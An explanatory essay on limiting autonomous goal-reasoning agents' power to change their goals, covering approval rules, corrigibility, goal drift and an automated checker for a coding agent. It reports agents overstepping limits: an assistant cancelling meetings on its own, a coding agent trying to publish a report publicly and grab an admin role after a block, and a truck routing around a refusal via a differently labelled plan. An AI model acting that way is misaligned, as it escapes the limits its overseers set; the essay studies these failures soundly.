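# Limits on an autonomous agent's authority to change its own goals

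## What is a goal-reasoning agent, and why was it allowed to change its goals?

In goal reasoning, an agent deliberates about which goals to pursue and may change them while it acts. The agent is a program that controls, for example, a robot submarine, an aircraft in a combat simulator or a ship in a training game. Most such programs contain a planner, which takes a starting state, a goal and a model of the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. In classical planning, someone else supplies the goal and the program cannot change it, so the planner either finds a way to reach it or fails. Researchers in several fields have worked for decades on agents without that restriction, and from about 2010 a group around David Aha at the US Naval Research Laboratory made them a separate research topic.

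One of the group's early agents was ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha presented in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010). ARTUE commands vessels in the TAO Sandbox, a US Navy simulator for training officers in anti-submarine warfare. In the Iceberg scenario, as McKenney and Ruml summarise it in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (2023), the operator (the human who assigns goals to the agent and may supervise it) initially gives ARTUE one goal, to carry cargo between two points. Then a severe storm begins and another ship starts to sink. ARTUE postpones the delivery and gives itself two more goals, to seek shelter and to rescue the people on the sinking ship.

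It helps to be strict about what changes in a case like this. If ice closes the route and the program works out another way to the same port, only the plan has changed. Ordinary planners do that too, under the name of replanning. If the ship puts in somewhere for fuel, it has gained a subgoal, which is a goal that the agent adopts only because it helps to achieve another goal, its parent. Take away the delivery and the reason to refuel goes with it. But rescuing strangers does nothing for the cargo, and no amount of reasoning from the delivery goal would produce it. Here the agent has put something else in the place of the assigned goal itself. (Seeking shelter is murkier. A sunken ship delivers nothing, so one could file shelter as a subgoal of delivery.)

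A survey by Swaroop Vattam and colleagues in *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila, 2013), a collection of eleven workshop papers, uses a human example to show the difference between replanning and changing goals. The crew of a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico hears of an explosion on a nearby oil rig, stops fishing and goes to rescue the workers. A replanning system in their place would have looked for a better way to catch fish. The survey also lists other reasons for an agent to formulate goals. It may have to settle for a weaker version of a goal it can no longer reach, such as a draft report when the deadline rules out a full one. It may also want to keep its options open or meet the expectations of the people around it.

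An agent can also set a goal aside without giving it up. In the same volume, Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated car that hits a patch of ice in the middle of a turn. Without the layer of software that reacts to surprises, the car steers harder to stay on its route and crashes into a building. With that layer, it suspends the route goal, follows its standing safety goals, steers in the direction of the skid, and brakes. It misses the turn, stops beyond the ice, then resumes the original goal with a new route. Few operators would object to that. Cases are harder when the agent does not return to the old goal, or when the operator would have preferred to take the risk.

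### The goal-driven autonomy loop

Molineaux and colleagues called their model of the process goal-driven autonomy (GDA). The planner gives the agent a plan and a set of expectations, which describe what the world should look like after each action. The agent then runs through four steps as it acts: (1) it detects a discrepancy between what it expected and what it observes; (2) it generates an explanation, which is a guess at the cause; (3) it formulates a new goal if the explanation seems to warrant one; and (4) it manages its pending goals, adding, changing or deleting some if needed, and picks the next one to send to the planner. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018), a review of the group's work, describes a small underwater vehicle that runs this loop while surveying a region. When the vehicle heard an unexpected engine, it explained the discrepancy as a vessel in range and formed no new goal.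 It explained active sonar pings as a hostile vessel hunting for it, and formed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. It returned to its survey when the pings stopped.

The survey was an assigned goal, given by the operator, and the retreat was a formulated goal, produced by the agent. The GDA model gives neither kind precedence. It does not specify which algorithm to use for each step, so an assigned goal outranks a formulated one only if a designer arranges it. In the underwater vehicle, rules gave each formulated goal a priority number, and the goal manager chose the one with the highest number.

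The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six in the Chesapeake Bay. This is good evidence that the machinery worked, but only modest evidence of the vehicle's judgement, because the hostile vessel was simulated even in the bay, the water was calm, and the team had decided beforehand that the vehicle should respond to a ping by retreating.

### When the ability is worth having

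Aha gives two conditions for letting an agent change its own goals, one about the operator and one about the designer. The operator must not always be available, because an operator who is always there can direct the agent. Underwater vehicles are the clearest case, since they may go for weeks without contact. Aha adds that goal reasoning can still be useful when an operator is available, though less obviously.

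The condition on the designer concerns what Aha calls the goal model. Write S for the set of situations the agent could meet and G for the set of goals it could hold. A complete goal model is a function

F: S → G

that gives the right goal for every situation. With such a function in hand there is nothing to deliberate about, and the agent just looks up the answer. Goal reasoning earns its place where nobody can write F in advance. Aha and colleagues had already given this as the field's reason for existing: in complex environments it is not feasible to encode by hand which goal the agent should pursue in every conceivable state.

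The gains from letting an agent change its goals can be large. Aha reports on a program that flies uncrewed wingmen for a human pilot in simulated long-range air combat, where the pilot may be distracted or gone at a critical moment. In 200 four-against-four engagements, it won 165 and lost 5 against an agent that former fighter pilots had helped design and that did not deliberate about unexpected events. The two programs differed in many other ways, so the result cannot be attributed entirely to goal change, but the full program also beat a version of itself with a simplified goal manager. These trials measured wins and losses, not whether a pilot would have approved each change of goal, though pilots who later flew with the program in the simulator generally liked it and reported a lighter workload.

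McKenney and Ruml doubt that any of this requires a separate faculty for goals. Their agent is a navy ship on a small grid that protects cargo ships from hidden submarines, and its single, unchanging objective is to minimize cost. Each move costs 1. A hit on the navy ship costs 10 and its loss costs 40, while a hit on a cargo ship costs 20 and its loss costs 80. Before each move, the agent samples possible positions for the submarines, plans a few steps ahead for each sample, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. In 200 random worlds, it did better than ships that followed a fixed patrol or chased the latest attack, and it began to patrol without being programmed to.

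McKenney and Ruml conclude that planning of this kind works just as well as GDA. Their experiment does not fully support this, because they never ran ARTUE or any other GDA agent in their worlds. Still, the objection is serious, and it matters for the question of authority whichever design is better. Their ship's objective stays fixed because the designers settled every trade-off beforehand by assigning numerical values, and anything without a value has no effect on the ship's decisions. McKenney and Ruml mention rescuing people from a sinking ship as something to add, but until somebody gives it a value, their ship has no reason to stop. Their design replaces the unwritable function F with a list of values that somebody has to complete.

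### Why the same gap makes bounds hard to write

A bound is a rule that limits which goal changes an agent may make, when it may make them, or whose permission it needs. A perfect bound would list exactly which goals are acceptable in every situation. An agent with that list would need little goal reasoning, because it could look up its situation and pick any goal listed there. So a designer who cannot write the complete goal model cannot write a perfect bound either, for the same reason. Designers have to use rough bounds that cover broad classes of situations. For example, "Never leave the survey region" is easy to write and check, but it keeps the vehicle in the region even when it ought to leave, and it doesn't prevent the vehicle from doing foolish things there.

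The early agents had a limit on their goals that nobody had to plan. ARTUE formulated goals from rules that experts wrote by hand, so it never adopted a goal that no rule mentioned. This also made it less capable, since, as Powell, Molineaux and Aha point out in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (2011), it could not respond properly to situations that the rules left out.

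To remove this defect, Powell and colleagues built T-ARTUE, an agent that starts without the rules and learns which goal fits which situation by asking an expert questions and taking criticism after each run. In the experiments, the expert was a program. T-ARTUE reached 90% of ARTUE's performance after 5 training runs in a submarine hunt and after 15 in Iceberg. It learned more slowly with less criticism, and with none it sometimes failed catastrophically because it had made a wrong assumption early on that it could not correct by asking questions.

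One example shows why watching what such an agent does may not be enough to supervise it. T-ARTUE may choose to seek shelter partly because of signs of a storm and partly because of where a helicopter is. An operator who saw only the goal would approve it, since it is correct, but the rule behind it is wrong and will fail when the helicopter moves. Handwritten rules limit an agent's choice of goals without anyone having to design a limit separately. Once an agent learns its own rules, that limit is gone and someone has to build another deliberately.

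### Where a bound can act

A compact notation, which Aha takes from a formal model by Michael Cox, shows where such a fence could stand. Let s be the current state and g the current goal. A function β returns the goal that the agent will hold next:

β(s, g) → g′

The new goal g′ may be the same as g. A classical planner is the special case in which the goal never changes, so β(s, g) = g in every state. At the opposite extreme, the goal of an agent with a complete goal model depends only on the current state, so β(s, g) = F(s). Goal-reasoning agents fall in between. Cox also gives the agent a set of permitted transformations from which it can compose a change of goal.

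Every bound restricts the inputs of β, its outputs, or who may trigger it. In the underwater vehicle example, s is a state in which sonar pings are audible, g is the survey and g′ is the retreat. A rule that the vehicle may abandon the survey only when it hears pings restricts the inputs, meaning the combinations of state and goal for which β may return a new goal. Allowing only the safe point as an alternative destination restricts the outputs. Requiring the vehicle to surface and get the operator's permission first restricts who may trigger β. Real bounds often combine these restrictions. For example, Aha's rule for absent operators allows the agent to consider alternatives only while nobody is available to consult and only within the operator's intent, which limits both inputs and outputs.

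The notation has no separate term for operator intent, which is what the operator wants achieved. The assigned goal may state that intent incompletely, and intent constrains the agent only if someone writes it into the state, the goal or the bound. The function β also runs repeatedly, each time on the goal it last produced. After two changes the agent's goal is β(s₂, β(s₁, g)), and a bound that compares each new goal only with the previous one no longer refers to the original goal g.

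### The field's own warning

Aha himself warned that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained". He asked how to ensure that an agent's decisions to change its objectives stay consistent with what the operator or commander intends, and he wanted guarantees that the agent would operate correctly both under direct oversight and alone. He thought such guarantees were hard to give when designers cannot predict every situation, and harder still when the agent learns its models as it operates. He therefore called for research on best practices for safe goal reasoning. In the paragraph just before the warning, he argued for agents that can object to an operator's command or even refuse it, for instance when they have information the operator lacks. He evidently saw no contradiction, but letting agents refuse commands is in tension with keeping them consistent with the operator's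 intent.

Two more terms help describe what could go wrong. Goal drift occurs when the goals an agent pursues gradually move away from those its operator assigned. The total change can be considerable even if each step is small and breaks no rule. Corrigibility means that an agent accepts, and does not work against, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. An agent is not corrigible if it ignores an order to return to its first goal or prevents the order from reaching it.

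Goal drift and resistance to correction are different worries because either can occur without the other. An agent may drift far from its assigned goal but return to it as soon as the operator notices and tells it to. Another may never drift, yet resist shutdown because it cannot achieve its assigned goal while switched off. Fixing one problem can even make the other worse. For example, a lock that blocks every change of goal prevents drift, but if it also blocks changes by the operator, the operator can no longer correct the agent's goal.

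## When must the agent ask before it changes a goal?

A designer can let an agent propose changes to its goals, rather than locking them, and give the operator some say in whether each change happens. How much say the operator has varies a great deal between systems.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It sets out ten levels of automation, from the human making every decision to the computer deciding whether to do the job, doing it, and deciding whether to tell anyone. The middle levels matter most for changes to goals because they distinguish consent, veto and report. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the human to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole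 job and must then tell the human what it did.

ARTUE, the simulated ship, broke off a delivery to rescue people from a sinking vessel. Under a consent rule, it would radio its operator and continue the delivery until the operator agreed to the rescue. Under a veto rule, it would announce that it was going to turn in five minutes unless told otherwise. Under a report rule, it would turn and then send a message. If the operator didn't reply, the ship would keep its old goal under the consent rule but adopt the new one under the veto rule. So a veto only protects against changes that the operator notices in time, and a report only helps with changes that someone can still undo.

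Some goal-reasoning agents never ask before changing a goal. The air-combat program that Aha describes changes its goal when the pilot orders it to, but also when its own rules produce a new one, for instance because a more suitable target has appeared. This is understandable in combat, where there may be little time to ask.

The levels don't help in choosing between consent, veto and report. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and critics later faulted them for lacking design guidance that the original report was not meant to provide. One agent can also operate at several levels at once, for example by needing consent to drop the mission but only having to report a short detour. The designer or operator then needs a way to record which rule applies to each change.

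### Writing down when to ask

*Directing Agent Communities* (Myers and Morley, 2001) describes Taskable Reactive Agent Communities (TRAC), a framework developed at the research institute SRI International. TRAC lets a supervisor attach guidance to a team of agents and change it as the work goes on. In the prototype, TIGER, simulated trucks and helicopters gather information after a hurricane in Central America. These are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which represent their beliefs about the world, their desires, and the intentions they have committed to. Each agent chooses from a library of ready-made plans when a new goal or event comes up.

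In TRAC, an agent may use any plan in its library unless guidance restricts it. A permission requirement obliges the agent to get approval before it takes a certain kind of action, as in "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks with Priority > 3". This is a form of consent, because the agent has already selected an action and the human supervisor accepts or refuses it. A consultation requirement instead leaves a choice to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.

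Each permission requirement describes the context in which it applies and the class of actions it covers. The context is what the agent believes, which goal it is serving and what it is currently doing. The class of actions is described using labels that designers attach to the plans. TIGER's labels cover ignoring a task, registering it for later, adopting it, abandoning it, postponing it and transferring it back to a coordinator. The agent ranks the plans that fit its situation and checks the best one against the requirements. If the plan matches a requirement, the agent asks the supervisor for permission. If the supervisor refuses, the agent checks the next best plan, and continues until it finds one it may use or has none left.

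The function β returns the agent's next goal. The context restricts its inputs, the labels restrict its outputs, and the need for approval restricts who may trigger the change. So TRAC can express every kind of restriction that a bound on β could need, but it can't ensure that the supervisor has named the right actions.

Suppose a truck is doing a priority-5 survey when it learns of a medical emergency of severity 8 that affects twelve people. The supervisor has told the trucks to respond to large emergencies whose severity exceeds the priority of their current task. The truck's best plan is to abandon the survey and go, so it asks, and the supervisor says no. Its next plan is to postpone the survey and go. This plan is labelled as postponing, which the requirement to ask does not mention, so the truck leaves without asking again. The supervisor may be content with that. But postponing the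 survey indefinitely would effectively abandon it, and the truck could not learn from the refusal what the supervisor was worried about.

TIGER would not detect the problem, because it detects conflicts only when one piece of guidance recommends a plan and another recommends against the same plan. Myers and Morley left conflicts that arise further downstream to future work. They also reported no trials with supervisors, so their prototype is evidence that a program can enforce such rules but not that people write good ones.

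TRAC allows rules that apply only while an agent is in radio contact, which partly accommodates vehicles that travel out of range. But a supervisor who is in contact may still be asleep, in a meeting or busy with another truck. Myers and Morley explain what an agent does when the supervisor refuses, but not what it does when the supervisor fails to answer.

### What waiting costs

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe facing this problem in their own research group at the University of Southern California in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Members of the group each had a software assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. Some of its decisions changed goals on the user's behalf. Cancelling a meeting drops one of the user's goals, and volunteering the user for a presentation adds one.

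The first version learned two decision trees from each user's past answers. One predicted what the user would want, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked. When the second tree's answer was to ask, Friday asked and then waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The group added a time limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. Performance improved, but once the system was running around the clock it produced some memorable mistakes:

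- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.
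- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he did not want to give, again after a time limit and a hasty generalisation.

The time limit solved the wrong problem, because Friday asked in cases where it had learned that the user should decide, and five minutes without a reply did not improve its own judgement.

Scerri and colleagues replaced this arrangement with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of handovers and actions that gain time. They write H for handing the decision to the human, A for letting the agent decide, and D for changing the arrangements with other people, such as putting a meeting off by 15 minutes. Under the old rule, H(5)A, the agent asked the human, waited five minutes, then decided alone. Under HDA, the agent would ask the human, then delay the meeting before taking the decision back.

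The agent compares strategies by their expected utility. For a strategy in which it asks, waits until time T and then decides alone, this is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] × [Q_A(T) − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of the human answering at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the penalty for having waited until t. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the rest of the expression covers cases where the agent has to decide. A delaying action adds a fixed penalty but moves the agent back to an earlier point on W, where the penalty for waiting is lower.

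An invented example makes the trade-off easier to see. Let keeping the old goal be worth 0. Changing to the right new goal is worth 10, and changing to a wrong one costs 20. The agent picks the right goal 80% of the time and the operator 95% of the time, and each minute of waiting costs 0.5. Then

agent decides alone: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

operator decides after t minutes: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 0.5t = 8.5 − 0.5t

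Asking is better if the answer comes within 9 minutes.

The agent usually doesn't know how long the answer will take. Suppose the average wait is five minutes, and the chance of an answer in the next minute stays the same however long the agent has waited. Each further minute then brings roughly a one-in-five chance of gaining 4.5, which is worth about 0.9, and loses only 0.5, so the agent should keep waiting. It should take the decision back only if something changes, for example if waiting does more harm once people have gathered in the meeting room, or if a long silence suggests that the operator has gone home. Friday's fixed limit didn't account for either of these changes.

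Now suppose a wrong goal loses 200 instead of 20. The agent's own decision is worth 8 − 40 = −32, and the operator's is worth 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 even if the answer is immediate. Keeping the old goal, at 0, is better than both. With stakes like these, letting the agent decide alone when a time limit runs out leads to the worst of the three outcomes, so silence ought to count as a refusal. This depends on the old goal being harmless. If the old goal takes the ship into a storm, keeping it may be worth less than −32. By the same arithmetic, a veto is reasonable only where the agent's unaided choice is already better than keeping the old goal, because an operator who isn't paying attention will not object.

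In the deployed assistants, Scerri and colleagues computed the best strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when outcomes are uncertain. Over several months, the assistants used it to make many thousands of decisions about whether to ask, which the group found consistently sensible. The group was judging its own design, though its members' own meetings were at risk. In separate experiments, agents decided alone more often when the penalty for delaying an activity was very low or very high than when it was moderate.

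Users still wanted guarantees that did not depend on anyone's estimate of how likely or how bad each outcome would be, such as always being asked in certain situations. So Scerri and colleagues added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require an action regardless of the calculation's result. These constraints resemble TRAC's permission requirements and have the same weakness, since somebody has to think of the right ones.

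### Does approval mean that anyone checked?

The example assumed that the operator is right 95% of the time, which is plausible for someone who has thought about the question. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether people who have to give consent do think about it. Thirty pilots of the Boeing 757 each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction contained incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, particularly under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were especially bad at noticing when the automation had carried out an instruction inappropriately.

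These pilots were trained professionals who knew the aircraft, so inexperience explains little of their performance. They did worse on implementation than on incompatible goals, which is mildly encouraging for goal reasoning because it suggests that people recognise a bad goal more easily than a bad way of pursuing a good one. In a survey, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred automation that needed their consent before acting, mostly because it keeps them in control. But high time pressure and workload moved their preference towards letting the automation act unless they objected.

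Much larger numbers have since come from language-model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions and can use tools. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked for permission before running many of those commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A better test is whether users approve plainly dangerous requests.

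Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

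There is reason to discount the result somewhat, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment and Anthropic published the study in support of a decision to stop asking users so often. But the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so the finding would hold even after a large correction. It also fits the pilots' behaviour and what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it.

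These requests concerned single commands, and a change of goal is bigger and rarer. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's data is a plan that Claude presents for approval before starting work. Users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual requests, so they do push back on the direction of the work. It is less clear that they reject the right plans, since a user can turn down a good plan as a matter of taste.

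The worked example can show how much this matters. Suppose now that the operator only accepts or refuses what the agent proposes. The agent's proposals are right 80% of the time, the operator accepts all the good ones, and the operator catches a share c of the bad ones. A refusal leaves the old goal in place, at 0. With the original cost of 20 for an error, asking is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − c) × 20 − 0.5t = 4 + 4c − 0.5t

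Asking is worth a wait of up to eight minutes if the operator catches every bad proposal (c = 1), but only about one minute if the operator catches 13.6%, as the testers did. If an error causes a loss of 200, the formula becomes 8 − 40(1 − c) − 0.5t, and asking beats keeping the old goal only if the operator catches more than 80% of the bad proposals. At 13.6%, asking yields −26.6 before subtracting for delay, compared with −32 for changing goals without asking. A careless approver therefore prevents more loss when errors are more harmful (5.4 against 0.5), but most of the loss remains, and the agent would do better to keep the old goal than to ask.

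Many users have stopped giving consent step by step. The Decoder reported that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, they have moved from consent towards veto. Anthropic found that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had a rule that approved some class of commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let through practically anything.

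### Handing the check to a program

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated checker the default for individual and team subscribers. Its written rules are a modern counterpart of TRAC's guidance. The checker allows an action unless it is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and it compares actions with what the user asked for. When the checker blocks something, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking permission for each action. The checker may not approve a few actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants one of these has to leave the mode or run the command by hand.

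As in TRAC, the agent is free by default, and after a refusal it moves on to its next idea, which can be worse than the first. In one case inside the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The checker blocked that and referred the decision to the user. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Although neither case involved a change to the assigned goal, both show why a limit on an agent has to cover substitutes for a forbidden action as well as the action itself.

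Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and another model did the grading. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the checker missed 12% of deliberately constructed attacks, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

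It is harder to judge how well such a checker would catch a change of goal. An agent told to fix a bug might redesign the program instead without ever issuing a dangerous command. To detect this, the checker must compare the agent's actions with the user's request, and Anthropic gives no separate catch rate for that comparison. The closest test involved prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file tries to redirect the agent to an attacker's purpose. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models that ran with the checker. However, the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, so the result is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the checker's effectiveness. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

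### Showing the operator the agent's reasons

A person reviewing a change of goal needs to see the agent's reasons for it. T-ARTUE, for example, was right to seek shelter, but its reason was partly wrong. A display that listed the helicopter's position among the agent's reasons would have let the operator spot the faulty rule.

Researchers on the Autonomous Squad Member project built a display of this kind for a simulated robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Aha cites their 2017 finding that showing operators a goal-reasoning agent's models and reasoning can increase both their awareness of the situation and their trust in the agent's decisions. He gives no figures for either effect. Awareness is more useful for approval, because an operator who knows what is going on is better able to catch a mistake. Greater trust could make mistakes harder to catch, because the operator may look less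 carefully, which is harmless only if the agent deserves that trust.

A display can also warn the operator that a decision is coming. Aha describes GRIM, a program that controls two simulated vehicles searching an airport and two office buildings after a disaster. GRIM measures progress on each search by the length of the search path that remains. It works out how that length should fall over time, along with a worst-case limit, and reconsiders the goal when the vehicles are about to cross the limit. It may then adjust the plan, make a new one or drop the goal. An operator who could watch the remaining length approach the limit would have time to think before the agent asked, which would reduce the harm caused by waiting and perhaps the number of careless approvals. The trials of GRIM counted how many goals the vehicles completed, so they don't show whether operators would use the extra time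 to check.

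## What may the agent change when no operator can be reached?

Aha reports that most goal-reasoning agents keep to the operator's commands unless they are in a fully autonomous mode, for example because the operator is unavailable. In that mode they may consider other objectives, as long as they stay within what the operator intends.

The operator could switch on the autonomous mode before launch, or the agent could switch to it when its calls go unanswered. If the agent decides, it partly controls its own freedom, because a submerged vehicle can restore contact by surfacing. A vehicle that could surface and ask, but stays down to save time, would still comply with the rule as Aha words it. A designer could close this gap by making the vehicle try to reach the operator before changing a goal, whenever the change can wait.

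An agent that cannot reach its operator may need the reason behind its goal to decide how to change it. Suppose an operator sends a vehicle to survey a stretch of seabed for mines because a convoy will cross it on Friday, but the assigned goal covers only the seabed. If the battery starts to fail, the vehicle needs information about the convoy to choose which half of the region to finish and to recognize that a survey completed on Saturday is worthless. The operator could write the reason for the survey into the agent as a higher goal, assign a value to each possible outcome, or list the foreseeable situations with the right response to each.

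Aha leaves the choice between these to future work. He asks how an agent should proceed when it cannot pursue a goal in its current form, and whether a more specific version might still satisfy the operator's intent. Meanwhile, the people who built such agents had to substitute something simpler for intent.

### One rule for one surprise

In the Naval Research Laboratory's underwater vehicle, handwritten rules did this job. The team assigned the vehicle three goals: to reach a starting point, to survey a region from there, and to return to its launch point. (The third goal was not a formality. Aha notes that in 2010 the US Navy lost four underwater vehicles, worth a million dollars together, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.)

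Under its rules, the vehicle continued its survey when it heard a ship's engine, but retreated instead for as long as it heard sonar pings. It had almost no other control over its goals. As in ARTUE, the rule set limited which goals the vehicle could adopt. It could not decide to follow the ship or go home early, because no rule produced those goals.

The retreat may not have matched the operator's intent. The vehicle took any pings as a sign of a hostile ship, so outside the team's scenario, a friendly ship using sonar would have caused the same retreat. The vehicle circled at the safe point until the ship left, and Aha mentions no limit on how long it would have waited. A ship that stayed and pinged all day could have stopped the survey without the vehicle breaking any rule. An operator who valued the survey more than the vehicle would not have wanted that.

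All 31 of the vehicle's trials succeeded, and six of them took place at sea. The ship was hostile in three of the sea trials and neutral in the other three. The neutral trials tested whether the vehicle would abandon its survey for no good reason, and it never did. But three trials are too few to be strong evidence, since a vehicle with a 50% chance of wrongly retreating from a harmless ship would still pass all three one time in eight. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018), who ran the tests, call the work "preliminary" and the scenario "notional".

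The rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so more trials of the same scenario would have shown little more about it. They would have tested the software that supplies the input, which can fail. During one of the group's tests, low-level control software lost track of the vehicle's motion, and the vehicle strayed well off course. The goal-reasoning program received no report of this, so no rule about goals could have helped.

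Sea trials are rare in this field. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (2022), from another group working on underwater vehicles, describes goal-driven agents that had so far run only in simulation.

### Desires and a briefing

The Tactical Battle Manager, the program that flies simulated wingmen for a fighter pilot, has a much wider choice of goals. Its designers gave it a set of desires, such as staying safe or disrupting enemy movements. Each desire is a function that turns the current sensor readings into a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that the situation satisfies the desire better. A goal is a list of preferred values for these numbers:

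g = ⟨pref₁, pref₂, …, prefₘ⟩

In an invented example with two desires, safety and disruption, an attacking goal might have preferred values of 0.4 and 0.9, and an evading goal 0.9 and 0.2. The program looks for a plan whose predicted outcome is closest to the preferred values. Its goals can therefore differ by degrees, but they can't include anything outside the designers' list of desires.

The program receives the operator's wishes for the day in a briefing at the start of the mission. The briefing describes the team, its tactics and the expected enemy, and it sets priorities among goals, for example by ranking a certain enemy aircraft above the others. It also limits the plans the program may use, for instance by setting a maximum attack speed. The briefing is closer to a statement of intent than anything in the underwater vehicle, because someone writes it for each mission.

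During the flight, unless the pilot orders a new goal, rules from combat experts determine whether a surprise justifies changing the program's goal. For example, if an enemy aircraft turns to attack, the program changes its goal if the enemy is close and ignores the event if the enemy is far away. The program can do this even when the pilot can be reached, so it has more freedom than Aha's rule for absent operators would give it.

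The program won 165 to 5 against the agent that former fighter pilots had helped design. Its refined reasoning about goals explains little of that win, since a version with every main component simplified still beat the same agent 133 to 23. A better comparison is with a version that noticed no surprises except incoming missiles. The full program changed its goals about five times as often as that version and beat it 124 to 53, so frequent goal changes evidently did not hurt its results and probably helped.

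But the trials could hardly have exposed a goal change that went against the operator's wishes. No pilot took part, so the program had no orders to depart from. Each aircraft began with the goal of destroying the enemy team while losing few of its own, and a team won by destroying the enemy team. The score therefore nearly matched the assigned goal, and any goal change that helped to win counted in the program's favour.

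One of the most frequent reasons for a goal change was a target of opportunity, meaning an enemy aircraft that had become easier to attack than the current target. A pilot might well object to some of these changes. For example, a wingman ordered to stay beside a damaged aircraft could leave it to shoot down an exposed enemy, and if the team won, this would not count as a failure under the measure used in these trials. Fighter pilots later led teams of one to three of these aircraft in the simulator, but the researchers asked them about mission performance and usability in general, not about individual goal changes.

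### Tasks with a budget for risk

Wilson and Aha (2021), in *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, tried another substitute for intent. The operator gives the vehicles a fixed library of tasks, such as surveying a region or taking a second look at an object that might be a mine. Each task T has a reward r(T) and several costs c₁(T), c₂(T) and so on, including time and risk. The operator also sets a budget Bᵢ for each cost. The vehicles then choose a set of tasks, and an order for them, that will

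maximise Σ r(T) subject to Σ cᵢ(T) < Bᵢ for every cost i

The time and danger involved in pursuing a goal change with the situation. Surveying a region becomes riskier if a ferry is about to cross it, so a vehicle may postpone that region or skip it. The operator only has to specify what is worth doing and how much time and danger to accept in doing it, so nobody has to write a rule about ferries. The vehicles also don't learn new ways to choose goals while they are underwater and out of contact, which rules out one way their choices could change unnoticed during a mission.

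Wilson and Aha tested this in a simulation of Boston Harbor with two underwater vehicles and two surface ships. The vehicles had three regions to survey within four hours. They could also loiter until a ship had passed, collect better data on it, or surface to send the operators a message. A vehicle accumulated risk points within 150 metres of a ship, at a rate that rose steadily to 100 points per second at zero distance. The risk budget was 1,000 points, which a vehicle would use up in 20 seconds at 75 metres.

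Four versions of the system, each with a different method for searching possible task sequences, ran five random variations of the mission. Only the version that used a method called GRASP did well on risk, staying within the risk budget on average. The other three did poorly on risk, as did an agent that never revised its initial plan. That agent exceeded the risk budget but earned the most reward.

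The vehicles could exceed their risk budget probably because it limited only the predicted risk. A planner could reject any sequence of tasks whose predicted risk was too high, but the ships kept moving, some of them between random points, so the actual risk could turn out higher. This could happen even though the vehicles always knew the ships' exact positions and speeds, which real vehicles would not.

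This is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring a breach of the limits on a goal-reasoning agent. The breach was of a limit on cost; every task the vehicles chose came from the operator's own library, so all of them were permitted goals. The result also doesn't show which agent served its operator best. GRASP earned the second-lowest reward of all the agents, and an operator who badly needed to find the mines might have preferred the agent that ignored the ships. The two budgets were supposed to settle that in advance, which works only if the operator chose the numbers well.

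### New observations from orbit

Spacecraft were generating goals on board well before these experiments. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, a program that NASA put on a satellite it had launched in 2000. A satellite in low orbit can typically communicate with the ground eight times a day for ten minutes each, so it is out of contact about 94% of the time. Some deep-space missions make contact only once in several weeks.

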